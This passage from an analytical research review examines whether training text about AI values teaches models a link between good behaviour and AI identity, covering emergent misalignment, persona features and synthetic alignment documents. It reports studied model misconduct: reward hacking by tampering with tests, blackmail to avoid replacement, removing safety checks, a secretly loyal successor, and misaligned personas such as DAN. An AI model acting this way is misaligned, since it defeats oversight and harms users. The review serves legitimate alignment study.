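However, the templates differed in more than their reference to AI. The AI template mentions empathy for non-human entities, while the other mentions only "welfare considerations", and it is the rest of the generation process that makes clear this includes animals. Part of the gain could therefore come from stating the value more plainly. A tighter comparison would attribute the same empathy to another group, such as vets or town planners.

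Naming the assistant identity in the system prompt raised compassion only slightly, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. If the documents had tied compassion to that identity, naming it might have had a larger effect. Perhaps post-training had already made the assistant the default character, so naming it added little. Or perhaps the documents had made the model more compassionate whichever character it was writing. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions of another character, such as a farmer or a pest controller.

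Brazilek and Tidmarsh are also inconsistent about their starting model. They first say that they trained the base version of Llama, but later explain a disagreement with another group by saying that their own models had already been through instruction tuning. These two starting points test different things. An instruction-tuned model already plays an assistant when it reads that AI systems care about animals, so it may apply this to its own character straight away. A base model has no such default and would have to make the connection during post-training.

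Another worry is that the same Gemini model wrote the documents and judged the answers. When the researchers used other models to write documents from the same template, ANIMA scores fell from 46.7% to 38.4% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with xAI's Grok-4-Fast. They suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it a better writer of value data, but a judge that favours its own style would give the same result. That bias can't explain the gap between the AI and non-AI versions, because Gemini wrote both.

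### How much of the value survives

In this experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, whereas reinforcement learning did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh give figures for fine-tuning from a separate experiment, in which they trained the instruction-tuned Llama either on documents about animals or on questions and answers with similar content. They followed this with ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals, and the ANIMA scores changed as follows:

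| Ordinary examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the documents had lost their advantage over the questions and answers, but the model hadn't necessarily lost the value. In another comparison, the researchers trained one model on animal welfare documents and a control on documents about urban density, then trained both on 5,000 ordinary examples. The animal welfare model still scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for the control.

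The subject of the later training also seems to matter. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a Llama model trained on 3,000 compassion documents. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general questions and answers, and another on 5,000 coding problems. On ANIMA's English questions, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after Dolly. After coding it was 65.2%, which wasn't significantly different from the starting score. Both sets of examples included a system prompt that called the model a helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant, so naming the identity during fine-tuning wasn't enough to protect the value.

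Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training erodes values learned earlier and, at least in English, harms moral reasoning more broadly. Some of their results suggest a simpler explanation, that the Dolly model's answers got worse in general. Its score also fell by 33 points on ANIMA's control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that clearly can't feel. A model that had only become less compassionate should still do well on those questions. On the English part of a broader test of moral reasoning, the Dolly model scored 46.4% and the coding model 71.9%, compared with 58% before either kind of fine-tuning. The study didn't apply the same fine-tuning to a copy of Llama that hadn't been trained on the compassion documents, so it can't separate the loss of the value from Dolly's other effects.

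The two papers report different effects of reinforcement learning on compassion. In the earlier paper, it left compassion intact. In the later one, a model trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness scored only 15.4% on a multilingual version of ANIMA, and one trained on coding scored 30.3%. Both papers used the same reward model to score helpfulness, so that doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the questions or the training settings.

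### Documents about AIs that behave well

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that avoided any doubt about the starting model by training from scratch. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) describing AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the aligned action, such as accepting oversight, in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

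The tests described similar situations and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own. Each prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. This is how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training text about AI | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
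|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The model learned something more general than the right answer to each scenario. Tice and colleagues built the synthetic documents around the article questions, with about 2,800 of each kind per question, so the drop from 45% to 9% on those questions could reflect close familiarity with the scenarios. But the drop was almost as large on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents.

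The effect of the misaligned documents is less impressive. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. The misaligned documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

The comparison with the filtered model is useful because it involves no synthetic text. Ordinary writing about AI raised the misalignment rate on the article questions from 31% to 45%. Models evidently learn a forward link from such writing even when no developer is trying to teach one.

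The researchers measured what they call an alignment prior, the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona. Their definition would also cover a human persona, such as a civil servant, but the main results are all for AI assistants. These results give P(X | A), the probability of good behaviour from an assistant, but not P(X | not A), the probability of good behaviour from other personas, which is needed to work out whether good behaviour has become a sign of an assistant.

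Suppose, for illustration, that the model expects people to choose the aligned action 55% of the time, and that the documents didn't change this. The rate for assistants rose from 55% to 91%. An ideal reasoner should now multiply the odds that the chooser is an assistant by 0.91/0.55, or about 1.7, after seeing the aligned choice, and divide them by 0.45/0.09, or 5, after seeing the misaligned one. So even documents with a very large forward effect would support only a modest inference from the aligned choice to an assistant, and a stronger one from the misaligned choice to a person. Both inferences would be weaker if the documents also made the model expect better behaviour from people.

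Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on preferred answers. This post-training included safety examples. When the system prompt described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

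The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing many clear examples of bad behaviour in training may have made that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. But they also found that some other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in misalignment, so this isn't a reliable way to improve a model.

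Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect was less durable than Tice and colleagues' because Tice and colleagues started with base models. The amount of text might also explain the difference. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens per model, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh used 5,400 documents of up to 2,500 tokens each, or at most 13.5 million tokens, about 400 times less. Timing is probably less important, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit when they added the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training.

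### OpenAI's test on a larger model

If a model has learned that AIs behave well, it should behave well even in tests that look nothing like the documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of this on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The OpenAI researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

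On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on text about aligned AI first. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three also behaved much better overall than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. Among other things, OpenAI tested whether the models would deceive users in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, blackmail someone who threatened to replace them, or remove safety checks to reach a goal. On most of these tests, the models trained on aligned documents did about as well as those trained on misaligned documents. The models trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, while those trained on misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult questions about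 human well-being.

Both models behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither set, and substantially better on those two tests. The researchers suggest that both kinds of document made AI alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of what the AIs in them did.

The last group of tests required the models to act. Some were coding problems that nobody could solve honestly, so a model that passed must have cheated. Others gave the models a chance to falsify a log or quietly break a rule. The model trained on aligned documents did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three models' average scores weren't significantly different.

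These results partly agree with Tice and colleagues'. Both groups found an effect on multiple-choice questions after post-training, and Tice and colleagues' main figures come from such questions. OpenAI also tested conversations and practical tasks, and the effect didn't carry over to them. It used only about 340 million tokens of documents, a sixteenth as many as Tice and colleagues, and added them after ordinary pretraining. OpenAI's researchers say that more text, an earlier start or another kind of document, such as one explaining the rules a model should follow, might work better.

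This makes the similarity between training and test text important for the reverse link. A model might learn from stories about honest AIs that honesty signals an AI in similar stories, but not in an email or a piece of code. The story of the warehouse agent and its nest is very different from a policy memo on urban planning. Failure on that story alone wouldn't rule out a reverse link in text closer to the training documents.

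### The argument that the link runs one way

Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not measure the reverse link, from compassion to AI identity. They trained the link from AI identity to compassion, reinforced the identity in post-training, then invoked it and measured compassion. They never gave a model a compassionate passage and asked who was likely to have written it. The statement in their footnote that "the reverse will not be true" is therefore a prediction. They support it only with a general remark that AIs represent knowledge in one direction, for which they cite nothing.

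As a point of logic they are right, but that would be so however models store knowledge. As a prediction about what a model will learn, the footnote needs three assumptions:

1. Training a model to get from A to B doesn't teach it to get from B to A.
2. A model learns that assistants are compassionate in the same way as it learns a fact about a named person.
3. The documents always put the assistant before the compassion.

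The best-supported claim is that training a model on a fact in one direction usually teaches it only that direction. Fine-tuned models that learned a fact in one order gave the right name no more probability than a wrong one when tested in reverse, and knowledge editing produced much the same result. The claim that "AIs represent knowledge uni-directionally" goes further than this evidence, because a model can still have links in both directions. GPT-5 can answer most reverse questions about Wikipedia facts, since its training data probably contains many of them in both orders. Some small models trained on family trees also applied a changed marriage to the husband's side without being shown it.

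**The assumption that assistants are like named people** is much shakier. Berglund and colleagues invented Uriah Hawthorne, so a model had to learn his name and link it to a description at the same time. "AI assistant" is already a common phrase with many associations, so a model can make the reverse inference by giving a familiar possibility somewhat more weight, without retrieving an obscure name. The value also appears in many situations, from pesticides to fox relocation, whereas each invented celebrity had a single description. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with categories of animals and objects, a set of interconnected facts was enough to produce some correct reversals, though far fewer than a prompt did.

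Other training data could also weaken the reverse link, from compassion to AI assistants. In most stories and news reports, whoever rescues a bird is human, so even after a few thousand documents about compassionate AI, an ideal reasoner would still usually guess that the rescuer was human. The experiments on named people didn't test this situation, because each description fitted only one person. They show that a model can miss a reversal that is certain to be correct, but not what it does when training makes the reversal only slightly more likely to be correct.

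**The documents keep to one order.** The sample documents in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own appendix contradict this assumption. The template does put AI first, but it is only a starting point for Gemini, which writes the rest of the document around it:

| Sample document | What comes first | What comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy memo | Wildlife welfare, in the subject line and opening sentence | AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest |
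| Policy memo, within one sentence | AI systems | Empathy for non-human entities |
| News article, headline | "Welfare-Conscious" | "AI Development" |
| News article, near the end | AI systems | "welfare considerations" |
| Research abstract | The welfare of city birds | No mention of AI |

The headline trains the model to predict "AI" after "Welfare-Conscious". If only one document in ten contained a phrase that put the value before "AI", the 5,400 documents would contain 540 examples. By comparison, Berglund and colleagues' models learned about each invented person from 30 sentences.

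However, a model can learn to predict the word "AI" without learning to identify an AI. In the headline, "welfare-conscious" describes how companies develop their systems. The policy memo begins with wildlife because it is about planning cities, and nobody in its opening sentence has shown compassion. From examples like these, a model might learn that text about animal welfare tends to lead to text about AI. To train the inference in the footnote, a document would have to describe someone's compassionate behaviour before identifying them, which none of the three sample documents does. An example would be "The adviser refused to approve the plan until the foxes had somewhere to go. The adviser was an AI."

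So the assumption is false about words but may be nearly true about speakers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have published the full set of documents, so anyone could help settle this by counting how often a document describes an agent's behaviour before identifying the agent.

### Co-occurrence and clusters of behaviour

The rest of the paper contains a different picture of how models learn, and it fits poorly with the footnote. Brazilek and Tidmarsh attach the footnote to a sentence about strengthening an association through "repetition and co-occurrence". But co-occurrence has no direction. A standard measure of it, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

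$$\text{PMI}(A, X) = \log \frac{P(A, X)}{P(A)\,P(X)}$$

How often two ideas appear together doesn't depend on which comes first. Suppose 10% of passages mention AI assistants, 10% mention compassion for animals and 5% mention both. The two then appear together five times as often as they would by chance. If a model mainly learned which ideas belong together, as the paper's account of its documents suggests, it would associate compassion for animals with AI assistants as strongly as the reverse. If it only learned to predict later words from earlier ones, which is the assumption in the footnote, the order would matter. Real training probably falls between these cases, since shared weights let a model learn broad associations but the loss rewards it only for predicting what comes next.

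Brazilek and Tidmarsh also rely on a less directional kind of learning in an appendix, where they describe a hypothetical model that has come to connect compassion with being unprofessional. They expect this model to become uncompassionate when someone prompts it to be professional. If the model learned that compassionate people are unprofessional, this is the contrapositive. If it learned that unprofessional people are compassionate, this is the inverse, which doesn't logically follow. Either way, the model would be doing more than repeating an association in the order it learned it. But a model might also behave this way because it had read directly that professionals keep their feelings out of their work.

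In their other footnote, they describe tight two-way links between the behaviours that make up a persona, and their results on human compassion fit this picture. The model trained on animal welfare documents, which never mentioned humans, scored higher than the urban density control on a separate set of questions about compassion for people and related behaviour (p = 0.007). The difference remained after later fine-tuning. One question asks how to stop a homeless person from begging outside an office, and an answer passes if it shows concern for the homeless person as well as the office worker.

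The paper's evidence that one kind of compassion leads to another is therefore firmer than its evidence that naming the assistant leads to compassion. But it still doesn't establish a two-way persona. The documents constantly mention "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which apply to people as well as animals, so the model may have learned a broader concept. The researchers also trained the model on compassion for animals and tested it on compassion for people, but didn't try the reverse, which they would need to do to show a two-way link.

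A persona in this sense also consists of behaviours, whereas being an AI assistant is an identity. The reverse link would follow from the persona footnote only if AI identity were itself part of the cluster, and if the behaviours evoked that identity as well as the identity evoking the behaviours. Training that repeatedly puts the words "helpful, harmless and honest AI assistant" beside compassionate behaviour might achieve that, but the persona footnote doesn't address whether it does, and according to the footnote about knowledge it doesn't.

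### How to measure the reverse link

Brazilek and Tidmarsh's two versions of the documents would make a good basis for a direct test. The models trained on them both saw a lot of text about animal welfare, but only one saw text saying that AI systems care about it. Researchers could give each model both forms of the warehouse story, one where the chicks are spared and one where the nest is cleared away. They would end the story at "The agent was" and record the probability that the model continues with "an AI" rather than "a person". The prompt must not mention AI, or the model could answer using the forward link from AI to animal welfare.

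Suppose the probabilities came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Documents in training | AI, if the chicks are spared | AI, if the nest is cleared | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare without AI | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Welfare linked to AI | 60% | 50% | 1.5 |

Most of the increase from 20% to 60% would have nothing to do with compassion. The second model mentions AI more often in both stories, simply because it has read so much about it. The odds of an AI are 1.5 when the agent spares the chicks and 1 when it doesn't, and only this difference would be evidence of a reverse link. Dividing the ratio for the AI version by the ratio for the other version also removes any link between kindness and AI that the model already had:

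$$R = \frac{\text{odds}_{\text{linked}}(\text{AI} \mid \text{spares}) \,/\, \text{odds}_{\text{linked}}(\text{AI} \mid \text{clears})}{\text{odds}_{\text{unlinked}}(\text{AI} \mid \text{spares}) \,/\, \text{odds}_{\text{unlinked}}(\text{AI} \mid \text{clears})}$$

If the one-way claim is right, R should be close to 1 across many such stories. In the example it is 1.5.

Tice and colleagues' models would allow an even cleaner comparison, because two of them were trained on equal amounts of synthetic text about AI, one with aligned behaviour and the other with misaligned behaviour. The story could be about an unnamed bookkeeper who finds its own mistake and either reports it or hides it. If the link also runs in reverse, the model trained on aligned AI should give a higher probability that the bookkeeper is an AI after the honest version, and the model trained on misaligned AI should do so after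 the dishonest version. A general tendency to mention AI more often wouldn't produce these opposite effects. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so this test wouldn't require repeating the training.

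## What models infer about a character from its behaviour

The best evidence that models infer a character from its behaviour comes from experiments that train them to misbehave in one narrow way. Researchers don't describe the kind of character who would do this, but the models then misbehave in other ways that such a character might.

### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and replies to them. Each reply contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. On a selection of open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions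 and dangerous medical advice among the results. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family.

The original study had two controls. Models trained on secure code behaved normally. The second control used the same insecure replies as the main experiment, but the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned either.

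Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on the teaching control can still give some misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class. In GPT-4o, the rate reached only 0.3%.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect.

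Wang and colleagues also produced broad misbehaviour with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about how to behave than 6,000 written replies do. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can easily produce broad misbehaviour, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Persona features

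Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the model was trained on bad advice, then added each one to the model's activity to test its effect.

The feature that most strongly controlled misbehaviour, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

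Because Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text from pretraining, these features probably didn't come from the bad advice. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model draw more on characters it could already write. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed every test of its behaviour.

The reasoning models sometimes named the character. Before o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, it often mentioned in its reasoning that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes referred instead to a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a rule-breaking chatbot that users ask ChatGPT to play. Qureshi reports that Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, also thinks the model is most likely playing a role.

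The change was easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, restored almost perfect behaviour on the researchers' questions. Training it on good health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice was unrelated to the original misconduct.

### Updating over characters

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is a general explanation for these results. They propose that training the assistant on a reply to a request makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply.

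In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule with many characters in place of two kinds of speaker. Let P(k) be the weight that the model gives to character k, and let P(y | x, k) be the probability that k would give reply y to request x. The new weight is

$$P(k \mid x, y) = \frac{P(k)\,P(y \mid x, k)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(y \mid x, j)}$$

where the sum covers all the characters. Suppose there are only three, and that the chance of slipping a flaw into a given piece of code is 1% for a careful assistant, 10% for a careless programmer and 50% for a saboteur. The starting weights here are invented too:

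| Flawed replies seen | Careful assistant | Careless programmer | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 2 | 18% | 35% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 13% | 86% |

The training data has a flaw in every reply, which suggests malice more than carelessness, because a careless programmer gets it right most of the time. After only one flaw, carelessness would be the better explanation, since most insecure code comes from people who are careless or untrained. With different starting weights, though, the same formula would have favoured the careless programmer for longer. The account could therefore have fitted either result, so its fit with the one that happened is only weak evidence for it.

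The teaching control is better evidence, because the replies don't change. If a user asks for flawed code to show to students, a careful assistant and a saboteur are about equally likely to supply it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reply is almost no evidence of which of them wrote it.

Taken literally, the formula would make the model certain that it was playing a villainous saboteur long before the 6,000th example. But the examples fit an otherwise ordinary assistant who sabotages code just as well, so no number of them could help the model distinguish the two. A model that has read many stories about villains, and few about people with this one odd habit, should favour the villain.

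Adding good behaviour to the training data ought to change that. Friendly, honest replies to ordinary questions are evidence against a character who is villainous in general, but not against an assistant who misbehaves only in certain situations. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly this when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt required answers written as Python strings, the rate was 25%.

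In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

### From traits to a name

In these experiments, models generalize from one kind of conduct to another. Dubiński and colleagues also describe a case in which a model infers an identity from traits, which is closer to the reverse link. The dataset, from an earlier paper on "weird generalization", has 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. No single answer identifies him. The questions all ask for an unusual answer format, and another 3,000 examples show the assistant behaving normally.

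After training on this data, GPT-4.1 still identified itself as ChatGPT in ordinary conversation, but when asked its name in the unusual format, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

A liking for Wagner is very weak evidence that someone is Hitler, but many weak clues can together be strong evidence. If 90 independent facts were each only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of anyone else, together they would multiply the odds that the person is Hitler by 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. Documents that attribute one value to AI assistants supply only one such clue, however often they repeat it. A distinctive set of traits could therefore suggest an identity much more strongly than concern for animals could alone.

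Marks and colleagues mention a similar result in which a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were still the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. The training data never gave the date, so the model must have inferred it from the vocabulary.

### A villain, or just not the usual assistant?

A model could draw two inferences from insecure code. If it has learned that villains write insecure code, it might reverse the link and treat such code as a sign of a villain. If it has learned that assistants write secure code, it might infer the contrapositive, that whoever wrote the insecure code isn't the usual assistant. The contrapositive doesn't identify the writer, who could equally be a villain, a poet or a tired student.

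*Re-Emergent Misalignment* leans towards loss as the explanation, since its full title describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. But losing safety training can't fully explain the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. OpenAI had still trained it to be a helpful assistant, so it could have lost that persona.

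OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, looked for that loss directly. It used the same autoencoder but examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of them related to explaining things, answering questions or giving advice.

The feature that fell furthest was more active than any other at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the researchers called it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it back up cut misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model they tested, without making the answers incoherent. So bad advice moves the model away from its usual character, as the contrapositive predicts.

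However, moving a model away from the assistant persona doesn't seem to be enough to make it act like a villain. Many of the features that restored good behaviour when turned up did little harm when turned down in the original model. Turning down the assistant persona feature made answers more "creative, abstract, and whimsical", but the toxic persona feature caused bad behaviour when turned up and restored good behaviour when turned down. Training on bad advice therefore seems to create both links, with the contrapositive weakening the assistant persona and the reverse link strengthening the villain persona.

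Neither of these is a link to or from AI identity. On web pages, the assistant persona feature responds to instructional writing, most of which people wrote, and a model could stop writing that way and still describe itself as an AI. Several of the characters that o3-mini named, including AntiGPT and DAN, are chatbots. The assistant marker already identifies the speaker, so the model never has to infer whether an assistant is speaking.

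### What cheating implies about the cheat

If models learn about a character from its behaviour, changing what a bad behaviour implies about the character should change how far misbehaviour spreads. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. The researchers gave a model information about such hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to coding.

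They then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that made cheating acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Marks and colleagues compare training without the line to praising a child for bullying, and training with it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

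It isn't clear how general the original effect is. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When they described the hacks in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, even though the prompt asked them not to, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. When the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. Their average misalignment score ended between 5.7% and 12.8%, and one test, which involved framing a colleague, accounted for most of the increase.

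Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models, before any of them had practised cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this effect. The documents described ways to cheat without particularly associating cheating with bad character, so a developer who writes about a behaviour may unintentionally teach a model about character.

Inoculation also has a side effect that doesn't look much like reasoning about character. Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler data during training. In most runs, this almost entirely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when it had no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt made the model call itself Hitler nearly 100% of the time, which makes sense because the prompt asks for an unexpected character. But the instruction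 "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made it do so at a substantial rate.

A reader who understood that instruction would conclude the opposite. The model seems to have responded more to the familiar words than to their meaning. A test of the reverse link could go wrong the same way if a story shared phrases with documents about compassionate AI, so researchers should include stories that use those phrases to describe a lack of compassion.

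### Training good traits

Models can also generalise from good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, wrote realistic conversations to test and train 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in settings from medicine to engineering. They trained one OpenAI model on a mix of these conversations (5%) and ordinary reinforcement learning data (95%), and a baseline on the ordinary data alone.

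The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good behaviour, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version of the experiment, where all the special data concerned health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on code.

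This fits the idea that training strengthens a generally good character, but the same paper has evidence that a single character doesn't explain all of a model's behaviour. Before running the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests across a range of OpenAI models. If models differed only in how good their character was, one that did well on honesty should also do well on most other tests. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but low enough that separate habits could explain much of the behaviour.

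The study doesn't tell us whether good traits evoke AI identity, because its tests only measure how well the assistant behaves.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, where they measured how human-like models seemed after learning a value. They took existing datasets in which people or models had chosen the better of two replies, and selected pairs in which only one reply expressed a given value, such as honesty or humour. They then trained eight open models to prefer that reply, separately for each of 15 values.

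Models trained to express one value tended to express related values too. Those trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained for justice also expressed fairness. The starting character also mattered. Post-trained models that were then trained for deception mostly went on expressing values such as transparency and accountability.

The researchers measured human-likeness with a benchmark that covers 14 behaviours, including claiming to have emotions or a body. On average, models showed more empathy and validated users more whichever value they had learned, even legality. Training for empathy also made models claim sentience and emotion more often. A version of Mistral trained for humour was more likely than the original to claim to have a physical form.

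When a model starts claiming to have a body after learning a value, this suggests that some values can evoke a human character rather than make the model identify more strongly as an AI. Models also make such claims without special training. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such slips to the many human characters in pretraining data.

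The rise in empathy is harder to interpret because the benchmark counts empathy as human-like, but chatbots are also known for it. When Arora and colleagues asked people to identify the values in a sample of replies, participants recognised violence 99% of the time and empathy only 38% of the time. The researchers think this is because people expect empathy from every language model and so don't remark on it. A more empathetic model may therefore have become more like a person or more like a typical chatbot.

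In addition to the training, these models received a system prompt telling them to express the value, which may account for some of the human-like language. The benchmark also doesn't measure the probability the model assigns to a speaker being an AI, so the study can't show whether any of the 15 values evokes AI identity in particular.

### Why the reversal curse doesn't prevent this

The reversal curse affects facts that appear in the training data in only one order. Links between conduct and character almost always appear in both. For example, one novel may call a man a miser and then show him counting his coins, while another shows him counting them long before anyone calls him a miser.

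A novel could show that a man is miserly without using the word. If he refuses to light the fire in chapter one, he is less likely to pay for the wine in chapter six, so next-token training rewards a model for inferring the trait from his behaviour.

By the time researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code, it has had an enormous amount of this practice, whereas Berglund and colleagues' models had never read about Uriah Hawthorne before:

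| Training data | What pretraining already provides | What the model does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of..." | Nothing, since he is invented | Can't name him from the description |
| Insecure code | Plenty of villains and their deeds | Misbehaves in other ways |
| Hitler's tastes and life history | His biography, told in many orders | Sometimes gives his name |

Compassion in AI assistants falls somewhere in between, because pretraining probably contains little text in which readers identify an AI by its kindness to animals. Behaviour that people already recognise as typical of chatbots, such as ending every answer with an offer of further help, would be different, because web users often quote such replies and then remark that a chatbot must have written them. In these posts, the behaviour comes before the identity.

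That could change as models learn from text about earlier models. Marks and colleagues think that such text already influences how new assistants behave. If an assistant became famous for sparing spiders, people would joke and argue about it, sometimes mentioning the assistant first and sometimes the habit, and later models might learn to treat the habit as a sign of an AI.

*Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Betley, Bao and colleagues, studied what models can report about themselves after being fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour that the training data never described. Models trained to take financial risks described themselves as bold or reckless, and one trained on insecure code described its code as insecure.

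The researchers also trained models to show a habit only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models could sometimes tell that their behaviour depended on something unusual in the prompt, but by default they couldn't say what it was. The training data always put the trigger before the behaviour, so naming the trigger meant working back from the behaviour. The researchers linked this failure to the reversal curse, and found that training on some examples in reverse order helped.

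In documents that link a value to AI assistants, the words "AI assistant" work much like the trigger. A model trained on these documents might learn to be compassionate when it is an AI assistant, and even describe itself as compassionate, yet be unable to say that its compassion depends on being an AI. The comparison is inexact because an arbitrary trigger, unlike "AI assistant", has no earlier associations for the model to draw on.

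### Choosing a character or building one

The account so far treats training as a choice among characters that already exist. Critics of the persona selection model object that a trained assistant may not be any of them. Long reinforcement learning could gradually turn the original character into a new one, for instance by loosening what counts as honest whenever that earns more reward. Some traits that developers want, such as being comfortable with having many copies of oneself, also have few precedents.

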